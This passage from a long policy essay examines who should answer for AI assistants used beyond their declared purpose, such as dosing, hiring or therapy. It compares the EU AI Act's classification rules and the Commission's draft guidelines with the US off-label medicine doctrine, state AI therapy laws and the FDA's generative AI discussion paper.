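Article 6(1) covers products that the EU already regulates for safety. Annex I lists the relevant laws, including those on toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an independent body checks that the product meets the rules. Where a product law lets manufacturers that follow official standards assess their own products, the European Commission says in its draft guidelines that choosing this option does not lower the AI system's classification.

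Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit, insurance, biometrics, critical infrastructure and emergency services, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A system intended for a listed use can still avoid high-risk classification if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only organises the information in CVs. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a system that profiles people cannot use this exemption.

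Annex III covers only a few uses related to medicine, such as triaging emergency patients and pricing health insurance. It does not list diagnosis, dosing or therapy. An AI system that does these things is high-risk only if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, and under European device law, the maker's stated purpose determines that. The European Commission says that Article 6(1) does not extend product law to products that law did not already cover. For most medical uses, then, classification under the Act still depends on the maker's declaration.

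Even this route may narrow, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices into a part of Annex I where, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, very few of the Act's provisions would apply. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not make this change, and the trade association MedTech Europe reports that medical technologies stayed under both the AI Act and device law. The proposal is still part of a separate reform of device law. The European Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German association TÜV-Verband, whose members carry out independent product assessments, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

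One part of Article 6(1) already works much as supporters of this view would like. A component counts as a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent harm. It also counts if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the maker intended. The Commission's example is an AI system that tunes a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or a carbon monoxide leak. When the EU amended the definition in 2026, it clarified the part about intent and kept the part about failure. The test applies only to components of products that the EU already regulates, so it does not cover a chatbot on a website.

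### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft of 19 May 2026 explains when a system with many uses has a high-risk intended purpose. It is the draft's most important passage for general assistants.

The European Commission describes a default under which a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Silence about a high-risk use such as hiring therefore counts against the provider, whereas under the declaration view it would normally mean that the assistant was not a hiring tool.

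The default applies "in particular" where the system's capabilities make the high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Capability therefore strengthens the case against a broadly marketed product, but the paragraph does not make it sufficient alone. A foreseeable use is part of the intended purpose if the provider never ruled it out, but misuse if the provider ruled it out properly, since misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

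Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples, positioning or overall presentation promote that use. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

Suppose the company from the three cases sells the same assistant software in Europe with three different sets of marketing material. The first set calls it "one assistant for every task" and excludes no uses. The second uses the same slogan and excludes hiring and medical advice in the terms, but the website shows a recruiter ranking applicants and a man asking about a rash. The third describes it as a writing and research assistant, repeats both exclusions in the instructions, contracts and sales material, and all its examples comply with them.

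| Marketing material | If the use is ranking job applicants | If the use is assessing symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, no exclusions | High-risk, because nothing excludes it | Probably not high-risk, because a general description does not make software a medical device |
| Every task, exclusions only in the terms | High-risk, because the website promotes what the terms exclude | Probably a medical device, because the website advertises a medical purpose, and so probably high-risk |
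| Writing and research, with consistent exclusions | Not high-risk | Not a medical device, so not high-risk |

As the top row shows, vague marketing is enough to make the assistant a high-risk hiring tool, but only a medical claim makes it a medical device. Paragraph 12 therefore has its full effect on employers, schools and lenders, but much less on the health questions that most concern the view's supporters.

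The paragraph also concerns what a provider writes. It does not require the third assistant to refuse when a recruiter uploads 40 CVs and asks for a ranking. A supporter of the strong version would find this unsatisfying, since a company could rewrite its brochures and leave the product unchanged.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament notes that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

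A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the rules apply can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This grace period will help the maker of a lift controller more than the maker of an assistant that receives a new AI model every few months, though the regulation leaves room to argue about which updates are significant.

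Paragraph 12 is still provisional. The consultation closed on 23 July, and *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance firm Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published it by early December. National authorities are likely to start from the final version when they classify a system.

### State laws on AI therapy

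Some American states avoid the argument about devices by regulating the service. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for work such as scheduling and record-keeping, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions independently. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

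Under the Illinois Act, a company cannot defend itself by saying that it never intended to make a medical device, which is close to what supporters of the view want. But the company's claims still matter, because the Act exempts self-help material that does not purport to offer therapy. A company that sells "companionship" can therefore argue that it does not offer therapy. Nevada's 2025 law relies on claims more explicitly, since it forbids AI companies from representing that their systems can provide professional mental health care.

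These laws are unusual. The Petrie-Flom Center counts more than 200 AI statutes in 48 states, and most are narrower measures on transparency, consumer protection and child safety. They may not all last, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

### Does this make every capable assistant high-risk?

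The obvious objection is that nearly every good assistant can rank applicants, grade essays and assess borrowers, and nearly every company advertises its assistant broadly. DLA Piper reads paragraph 12 as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that this presumption may be hard to rebut. It adds that many companies already promote their assistants for recruitment and public-sector decisions.

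The provider of an assistant classified as high-risk would have to manage risks and quality, govern its training data, keep detailed technical documentation, monitor the product after sale and enter it in a public EU database. Unlike American device law, paragraph 12 classifies the whole system, so an assistant could become high-risk because of a hiring use that few of its customers try. If most assistants were classified as high-risk, the label would do little to help regulators decide where to look.

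Supporters reply that a company that doesn't want to sell a hiring tool can avoid the rules for hiring tools by saying so everywhere and no longer showing recruiters in its advertisements. They argue that a company that does want recruiters as customers has little reason to object to those rules. This is a good answer for companies that promote a use listed in Annex III, which are the companies the moderate version targets. It is less convincing for a company that has truthfully described its product as general and must now go through Annex III and exclude each use it has not tested.

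The reply is also stronger if the exclusion has some effect on the product. Many Annex III uses are easy to recognise, such as a request to rank 40 named applicants, and an assistant could decline them with little harm to anyone else. Health uses are harder to exclude because questions about symptoms overlap with questions about diet, sleep or a worrying news story, and a flat refusal may hurt the person who most needs to hear that chest pain is an emergency.

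One EU rule already takes capability into account while giving providers a realistic way to comply. Regulation 2026/1744 bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to its recitals, the ban covers systems intended for this. It also covers systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. These measures can include filters, refusal training and abuse detection. A provider may build a model that can make realistic images, but it cannot rely on terms of use that forbid the obvious abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

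This version of the view is easier to defend than the claim that capability alone determines intended use. It requires a company to make reasonable efforts to prevent a foreseeable use, but accepts that some users will get round them. Legislators could agree on it partly because almost nobody wants the banned images. For medical advice, they would first have to decide which answers an assistant should stop giving, which Weissman's overdose scenario suggests will be difficult.

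### What the view implies for the three cases

In case A, a supporter of the strong version would treat the assistant as a dosing tool because it can calculate the dose and doctors will predictably ask it to. The moderate version applies only if the company encouraged this use, for example with a web page that shows clinicians how to use the assistant on the ward. If it did, its ban on medical advice should not protect it. The paediatrician would still be responsible for checking the dose under either version, since the view adds a duty for the company without removing hers.

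In case B, the toy firm has openly declared the use, so there is no disclaimer to override. The view matters more for the company behind the assistant, which could not rely on its adults-only terms if it had sought toy makers as customers. The European test based on failure may also apply to the toy. The European Commission counts wrong outputs as failures and serious psychological trauma as harm to health, so a system that talks to a six-year-old about anything could well qualify as a safety component, although the Commission says that one which only recommends music in a toy does not. If the toy also belongs to a category that needs outside assessment, the high-risk rules will cover it from August 2028.

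The view seems to fit Case C best. The company knows that teenagers confide in its assistant. If it also gives the assistant a warm manner and advertises it as always ready to listen, the view implies that its age limit and ban on medical advice should carry little weight. Existing law gives the 15-year-old only part of the protection that the view would. Illinois could act if the conversations amount to therapy. In Europe, emotional support is not an Annex III use, and device law requires a medical purpose. If the company markets the assistant for every task, the assistant may still become high-risk because it can rank job applicants. The provider would then have to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, but the teenager's protection would depend on a use unrelated to his own.

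## The view that whoever changes the use should answer for it

A hospital that turns a writing assistant into a triage tool decides which patients the tool will sort, which nurses will read the results and whether anyone checks them. The company that made the assistant may never hear about the change. On this view, whoever decides to redirect a product should answer for the new use, while the maker still answers for the use it declared.

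### Why responsibility might follow the change

The person who redirects a tool usually knows more about the new setting than the maker could. A firm that builds an AI assistant into a toy knows that its customers are six years old and inclined to believe what a toy tells them. It chose to sell to them, and it could have bought a different model or left out the chat function. It can also watch twenty children play with a prototype before shipping. The assistant's maker has never seen the toy, so it can't do any of this.

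The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an accident arises from a new use of a product, that will often be the person who introduced the use.

The view also allows for useful unplanned uses. A maker that had to answer for everything its customers did would have good reason to forbid most uses it hadn't planned, and to read conversations to enforce the ban. If the person who changes the use is responsible instead, a teacher who finds a good new use for an assistant doesn't need the company's permission, as long as she is willing to answer for the result.

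But the person who changes the use doesn't always have this knowledge or control. Someone who puts a chatbot to a new use cannot inspect its training data and may not notice when the company replaces the underlying model. A hospital can at least run a trial first, which a patient at home cannot. Medicine has assigned responsibility this way for decades, so it is the best place to learn what is needed to make it work.

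### How the off-label doctrine works

The doctrine starts with a limit on the FDA, which does not regulate the practice of medicine. The states license and discipline clinicians. In 1997, Congress wrote this limit into law for devices. Under section 396 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, the device rules do not restrict a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer "any legally marketed device to a patient for any condition or disease" within a legitimate relationship with that patient. The FDA has long taken the same position on drugs.

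In 2020 the FDA banned electric shock devices used to stop self-injury and aggression but left similar devices legal for other purposes. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2021, in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. FDA*, because banning a device for a single use interfered with medical practice. Congress responded in 2022 by allowing the FDA to ban a device for particular uses. This narrowed the freedom to depart from a label, which exists because legislators chose to grant it.

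Clinicians are still answerable for how they use this freedom. A doctor who departs from the label must meet the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful doctor would do for that patient. If she doesn't, she risks a malpractice claim or a complaint to the licensing board. The FDA advises doctors who use a product off-label to know it well, rely on sound medical evidence and keep records of its effects.

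The maker has much less freedom than the doctor. If it promotes the unapproved use, officials can treat the promotion as evidence of a new intended use. Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009 to settle US allegations that included off-label promotion of the painkiller Bextra. The restriction protects the approval system as well as patients, because a firm that could win approval for one easy use and then advertise others would have little reason to pay for trials of those.

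A complete ban on communication about unapproved uses would keep useful findings from doctors, so the FDA allows some. Its January 2025 guidance covers scientific information that firms send to clinicians about unapproved uses of approved or cleared products. If a firm follows the guidance, the agency does not intend to treat such a communication, by itself, as evidence of a new intended use. Under the guidance, the studies should be scientifically sound, and the firm should state that the FDA has not approved the use, describe the studies' limitations, and keep the material separate from its advertising. The guidance does not cover messages to patients.

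#### The free-speech limit

The Constitution also protects some off-label promotion. Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for the maker of Xyrem, a powerful sedative the FDA had approved for people with narcolepsy. A doctor cooperating with investigators recorded him discussing the drug for other conditions, such as fibromyalgia, and for patients as young as 14. The label warned that nobody had established the drug's safety in patients under 16. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug.

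In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to overturn the conviction. It held that the government could not prosecute drug makers and their representatives merely for speech promoting the lawful off-label use of an approved drug. The majority reasoned that because doctors may lawfully prescribe off-label, withholding truthful information about such uses makes their decisions worse.

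The ruling binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it does not protect false or misleading claims. The court also left open whether prosecutors may use promotional speech as evidence of a firm's intent, and the FDA still uses it that way.

AI companies would have trouble using *Caronia* to defend medical advertising for a general chatbot. The decision assumed a drug that was already lawfully on sale for at least one medical use, and a chatbot that becomes an uncleared device because of its company's advertising has no such use. But as long as the chatbot is not a device, the promotion rules don't apply, and the company can publish the chatbot's scores on medical exams. The off-label system lets doctors use products in unapproved ways but limits how makers promote those uses, and chatbot companies have so far had little need to accept that limit.

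### Why children's doctors depend on it

Off-label use is especially common in children's medicine because firms have historically tested most drugs on adults. Trials in children are slow and expensive because researchers need separate age groups, few children have any given disease, and parents hesitate to enrol them. The resulting sales are often small. A paediatrician who prescribed drugs only for their labelled uses would have to leave many sick children without a treatment that adults routinely receive.

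A doctor cannot just scale an adult dose down by a child's weight, because children's bodies absorb and clear drugs differently. In the 1950s newborns died after doctors gave them doses of the antibiotic chloramphenicol that their immature livers could not break down. Paediatricians learned from such disasters and now have specialist dosing handbooks that record what the profession knows about drugs whose labels omit children.

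Congress has also tried to get more drugs tested in children. Since 1997 it has offered extra months of market exclusivity to firms that study a drug in children at the FDA's request, and since 2003 the FDA has been able to require paediatric studies of many new drugs. No similar scheme rewards or requires studies of how chatbots perform for children, so undeclared use can continue for years without producing the evidence needed to make it safer.

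### Does the doctrine carry over to chatbots?

Off-label use of medicines is tolerable because a trained professional prescribes them, regulators have authorised them for another use, there is published evidence, and patients give informed consent. Chatbots lack some of these safeguards even when the user is a doctor.

#### The trained intermediary

An off-label drug is normally prescribed by someone who knows what it does and can be struck off for using it recklessly. A paediatrician who asks a chatbot for a dose fits this pattern because she can check the dose in a handbook. It is harder for her to check advice when she sees only part of it. Bettelheim and Owens, in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (2026), describe two such problems that worry doctors and lawyers. An AI system may misjudge the urgency of a case without the attending doctor knowing, or it may recommend a plausible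 treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that she cannot check.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest group of American physicians, wants to keep physicians as the intermediary. Its members voted in June for policies under which AI supports physicians' judgment rather than replacing it, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). A consumer who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a blood thinner before a dental appointment has no intermediary, so she makes the prescriber's decision herself.

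Medical devices may also soon reach patients without a doctor as intermediary. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over generative AI devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Section 396 relies on the FDA being able to distinguish the product from the practitioner who uses it, but software that examines a patient and chooses the treatment is a product that does some of the practitioner's work.

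#### The authorised baseline

A doctor who prescribes an approved drug off-label can rely on its known side effects and dose range, and the drug's active ingredient stays the same. A general-purpose AI assistant has no authorised use to start from, and the company can change the model overnight.

A clinician who uses a cleared product outside its label has a baseline to reason from. For example, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an insulin app, for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician considering it for a 17-year-old with the same disease would know how the app calculates doses, which limits it applies and whom the company tested it on. Using it for that patient would be off-label use in the strict sense, and the medical analogy fits such cases well.

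#### Published evidence

Medicine itself often fails to meet this condition. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21 per cent of the American prescriptions it studied were off-label, and that 73 per cent of those had little or no scientific support. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale and colleagues, 2016) followed about 46,000 adults in Quebec. Off-label prescriptions without strong evidence led to harmful drug reactions at a rate about 54 per cent higher than prescriptions for approved uses, while those with strong evidence led to them at about the same rate as approved uses.

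These findings partly support the view, because a trained person can safely use a product off-label when good studies exist. But they also weaken it, because responsibility alone did not make doctors wait for the studies, even though they faced malpractice claims and the loss of their licences.

Studies of chatbots go out of date faster than studies of drugs. A drug trial stays relevant for decades, whereas the models that Weissman and colleagues tested on medical emergencies in 2024 are already obsolete. A hospital with the staff to do so can repeat a test on its current version, but a consumer will rarely know which version she is using, let alone whether anyone has tested it on her question.

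#### Informed consent

American courts have generally not required doctors to tell patients that a use is off-label, as long as they explain the material risks and the alternatives. Even this limited consent is difficult when a doctor uses a chatbot, because the doctor cannot tell the patient its error rate if nobody has measured it. The patient may also not know that the doctor used a chatbot.

The view seems to fit consumers better, since an adult who asks a chatbot about her own rash has chosen to take the risk herself. But her only warning may have been in small print, which is weak evidence that she understood the risk. And many people ask on behalf of someone else, such as a baby with a fever, who has not agreed to the risk.

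The analogy with medicine is therefore reasonable for a clinician who can verify a particular answer, but poor for a consumer, who has at most a weak form of consent and none of the other three.

### The AI Act's counterpart

European law applies the same idea to companies and public bodies, but with heavier consequences. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the relevant provision. Under Article 25(1)(c), any "distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party" takes on a provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The provision expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. Two neighbouring rules cover firms that put their own name on a high-risk system and firms that substantially modify one.

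An American doctor who uses a medical product off-label has to exercise good judgement. Once the high-risk rules apply, a European firm that repurposes an AI assistant for hiring will have the same duties as the maker of a purpose-built hiring tool.

#### What the first provider still owes

Under Article 25(2), the first provider then no longer counts as the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider, hand over the necessary information, and give the technical access and help that the new provider can reasonably expect. It may protect its trade secrets.

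The exception is important for chatbots. The first provider need not hand over its documentation if it has "clearly specified that its AI system is not to be changed into a ...". Read literally, the exception cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the first provider. But its closing words mention only documentation, so the legislators probably meant to remove only the duty to help.

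The first provider's description of its product therefore determines who is responsible when an employer starts using it to rank job applicants. The table below assumes that the European Commission keeps its draft position that broad marketing without exclusions makes a system high-risk from the start.

| How the first provider presents the assistant | Who has the provider's duties for hiring | Must the first provider help? |
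|---|---|---|
| For every task, with no exclusions | The first provider, because the system was already high-risk | It has the full duties itself |
| For writing and research, with no mention of hiring | Probably the employer | Yes |
| For writing and research, with high-risk uses ruled out everywhere | Probably the employer | Probably not |

The last row is awkward for this view. The employer is supposed to answer for the change because it can check the new use, but the exception lets the first provider withhold information the employer needs for that check. Without it, the employer may be unable to complete the assessment, and the rule would in effect ban the new use. That may be sensible if the first provider had good reasons to exclude hiring, but it is harder to defend if the provider excluded every high-risk use by default to avoid the duties.

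A provider's mistake could also shift responsibility to a customer. Article 25(1)(c) covers a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. A provider that wrongly decides its system is not high-risk might argue that the first customer to use it for hiring has become the provider. An authority would probably reject this argument, but the wording gives it some support.

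#### What deployers owe

An organisation that uses a high-risk system for its declared purpose is a deployer, with lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to carry it out. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell its workers before it uses such a system on them.

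The duty to follow the instructions makes these rules different from those in American medicine. A deployer that uses a high-risk system outside its instructions breaks the rules, however careful it is, unless it takes on the provider's duties. But Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems, so a clinic that uses an ordinary assistant to answer patients' letters has none of these duties.

### Who defines the purpose?

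DLA Piper takes this view further than the Act does. The firm argues that the user of a multi-purpose system, not the general-purpose AI provider, "defines the 'intended purpose' in the regulatory sense", because the user decides what to do with the system. A user who chooses a high-risk use may then take on a provider's obligations under Article 25.

The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, which contradicts DLA Piper's reading that each user sets the purpose by using the system. The European Commission's draft guidelines likewise make the provider responsible for assessing whether its system is intended for a high-risk use. DLA Piper's reading would also make the idea of misuse meaningless, because no user could ever depart from the intended purpose.

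The second half is more persuasive. Under Article 25, a user can take over the provider's role, and the new provider's intention is then the one that matters. DLA Piper's conclusion can therefore be right for an employer that builds a hiring process around an assistant, even though its reasoning is wrong. The firm also concedes that the Commission's draft position on broadly marketed systems complicates its argument.

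Neither the definition nor Article 25 specifies when a use becomes a change of purpose. Suppose a manager pastes four CVs into a writing assistant and asks which candidate looks best. That seems to be a single instance of misuse. If her company then writes a standard prompt, trains its recruiters to use it and sends every application through the assistant, it has plainly given the system a new purpose. A workable test might be whether an organisation has adopted the use as a regular practice. But a company could then avoid the duties by letting its staff improvise and writing nothing down.

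The Commission announced in a footnote to its May 2026 draft that separate guidelines on Article 25 will explain in more detail when a third party becomes a provider. Those guidelines do not appear to have been published by early December, so companies still have to guess when this happens.

#### Can a private user become a provider?

Article 25 probably does not cover private users, because they are not deployers and Article 2(10) separately exempts them from deployers' obligations. However, Article 25 also applies to any "other third-party", with no exception for private life, which leaves a little room to argue that it covers them.

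A court would have good reasons not to read them literally. The provider's duties include a quality management system and years of record-keeping, which make no sense for a man asking about his knee. His question would not turn the assistant into a high-risk system anyway, since self-diagnosis is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses and one person's question does not make software a medical device. Cases at the edge of private life are harder, such as a couple who ask an assistant to rank applicants to be their nanny. They are employers, and hiring is on the list, but few people would call their search a professional activity.

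The position changes if a private person offers the result to others. Someone who configures an assistant as a depression coach and publishes it under her own name has put a product on the market, even if she charges nothing.

### The reply from doctors and hospitals

Groups representing clinicians and hospitals, who would be responsible under this view, have objected to it. Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) that they answered the FDA's discussion paper by asking the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices.

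In its comments, the AMA called for oversight in proportion to risk. The American Hospital Association filed recommendations on 19 October, the last day for comments (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). In an earlier consultation on how AI devices perform after sale, it had written to the FDA on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, asking for standards under which vendors and developers would evaluate their products after deployment (AHA, 2025). Healthcare Dive reported that other medical groups in that consultation similarly wanted manufacturers to be responsible for reporting problems.

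The groups have an obvious interest in the answer, but their argument has merit. Only the developer knows what changed between two versions of a model, and only a developer with many customers can see that the same error has occurred in thirty hospitals. A rural clinic with two doctors cannot seriously evaluate a language model. The argument is weaker for facts about the clinic, such as whether its nurses have time to read the warnings.

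The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. The comments concern medical devices, whose makers have declared a medical purpose. A doctor who uses such a device as directed has not changed its use, so this view gives her no extra responsibility. The AMA's later proposals make nearly the same distinction. Bettelheim and Owens report that in November it asked for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. That protection would not cover a doctor who used a general assistant against its maker's instructions.

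*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes the AMA's October framework as dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) adds that each group has distinct responsibilities. The AMA's November policy would also hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors if they required the use of a particular AI product. This is close to the reasoning behind the third view, since a doctor whose employer imposes a tool has not chosen it.

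Bruce reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide which party covers the other's losses. These clauses can defeat the purpose of holding whoever changed the use responsible, because they may put the cost on the side that had less bargaining power when it signed, even if the other side knew more about the risk.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked the FDA to make clinician oversight central to the design of its rules, along with patient safety and practicality. Doctors and companies therefore agree that a clinician should supervise the AI. They have not settled how much responsibility she should bear when she had forty seconds to review its output.

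### What the view implies for the three cases

In case A, the paediatrician answers for the dose. She chose to ask an assistant whose terms exclude medical advice, she knows the child's weight and kidney function, and she can check the result against a dosing handbook. If her hospital told its doctors to use the assistant for dosing, much of the responsibility should pass to the hospital. European law is less clear about her responsibility. Asking one question looks like misuse rather than a change of purpose, so Article 25 probably does not apply to her. A hospital that made the assistant its regular dosing tool might become the provider of a high-risk system, but only if device law required an outside assessment, and hospitals that make devices for their own use follow lighter device rules.

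Case B suits the view best. The toy firm picked the children, put its name on the box and could test the toy before selling it. If the assistant counts as a high-risk safety component of a toy, Article 25(3) makes the toy's manufacturer the provider when the two are sold together under the manufacturer's name. The firm still needs the AI company's help, because a model update could change how a toy speaks after the firm has tested it. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The firm would be wise to have the agreement cover updates.

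In case C, the person who changed the use is a 15-year-old boy with depression. He did not weigh the assistant against a therapist, he cannot tell good advice from bad when he most needs it, and no law treats him as a provider or a deployer. An adult who confides in a chatbot arguably accepts the risk herself, but the reasons for the view do not apply to a boy of 15. His parents did not change the use either, and may not know about it. A supporter of the view must then either leave him to bear the consequences or accept that the company must answer for a use it did not choose.

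## The view that duties should attach to the model, whatever its use

One way to avoid leaving the 15-year-old with the consequences is to give the model's developer duties that don't depend on anyone's declared use. Supporters of this view argue that a declaration cannot limit a product with open-ended uses. They say the developer should therefore test what its model can do and how it tends to behave, tell other companies about the weaknesses it finds, and keep monitoring the model after release, whether people use it to write cover letters or to ask about insulin.

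Under the other views, somebody has to decide what a product is for before anyone has a duty. Even officials who let a product's capability override its declared use must first classify an assistant as a hiring tool or a medical device. Attaching duties to the model makes that step unnecessary. It also covers faults that only the developer can properly repair. A model that agrees too readily with frightened people will do so in a toy, a clinic and a companion app, and the firms using it can do little more than work around the problem.

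### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

European legislators argued about this view between 2022 and 2024. The European Commission's 2021 proposal tied duties to a system's intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states' governments proposed applying an adapted version of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could have high-risk uses. A provider would be exempt if it excluded, in good faith, all high-risk uses in its instructions.

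In April 2023, more than 50 researchers and policy specialists argued in a brief from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, that a standard legal disclaimer should not release developers from responsibility for their choices about data and design.

The European Parliament went further that June. Its version required developers of "foundation models", roughly today's general-purpose models, to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November, arguing that the risk lay in applications and that codes of conduct were enough for the models. The December 2023 compromise required documentation from developers of most general-purpose models and kept the duty to reduce risks only for developers of the most capable ones. The final wording mostly does not cover a foreseeable error such as a wrong dose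 for a child, which Parliament's version could have covered.

### What a model developer owes in Europe

As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 class a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even above that threshold. A firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change takes more than a third as much computation as the original training, which is far more than a toy firm would need to adjust an assistant's manner.

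The Act's heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

| Duty under the AI Act | Which general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities | All, except open-source models without systemic risk |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | All, except open-source models without systemic risk |
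| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | All |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack | Only models with systemic risk |

The information for builders should let them understand what the model can and cannot do. At a minimum, it covers the model's design, its licence, the type and origin of its training data, its acceptable-use policy and the tasks "that the model is intended to perform", so even a duty attached to the model includes declaring an intended use. The minimum list does not include test results, so a toy firm would learn that the assistant is for adults but might not learn how it answers six-year-olds. Users such as doctors and teenagers have no right to the documents, and when a company builds a chatbot on its own model, nobody outside the company receives them under this duty.

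The EU AI Act's duties for systemic risk leave out most ordinary harm. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. One child receiving a wrong dose does not meet this definition. Even a thousand wrong doses would be hard to fit under it, because a weaker model would probably make the same mistake more often.

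Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. These do not include the risks of a hurried paediatrician using a general-purpose product.

The rules on serious incidents do cover a single patient's death or serious harm to their health. The developer of a systemic-risk model may have to report such a case to the Commission's AI Office, but only after the harm has occurred.

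The model duties have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong, but the Commission can use them only to enforce the duties in the Act, none of which requires a model to answer a question about a rash correctly.

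### The FDA's discussion paper

The United States has no federal counterpart to these duties. In medicine, the nearest thing is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the agency published for comment on 18 August 2026. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices preceded the key guidance by several years.

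The FDA rejects the central point of this view. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The FDA would assess the finished device as people will use it, not the model on its own. As Covington points out, the agency does not explain which functions are devices, so its discussion paper does not settle whether a consumer chatbot is one.

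The FDA's reasoning is closer to this view than its conclusion is. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency concedes a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing of a representative sample. The FDA is therefore considering a test of general abilities, inspired by the exams that medical practitioners take, which don't cover every patient a doctor will meet either.

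#### Two axes of risk

The FDA would first place each function on two axes. One measures how independently it acts, from neutral information, through advice that directs the user, to action under a clinician's supervision and finally action without any. The other measures how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. These examples from the paper, as Innolitics reports them, show how the axes combine:

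| What the product does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Tells a person with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

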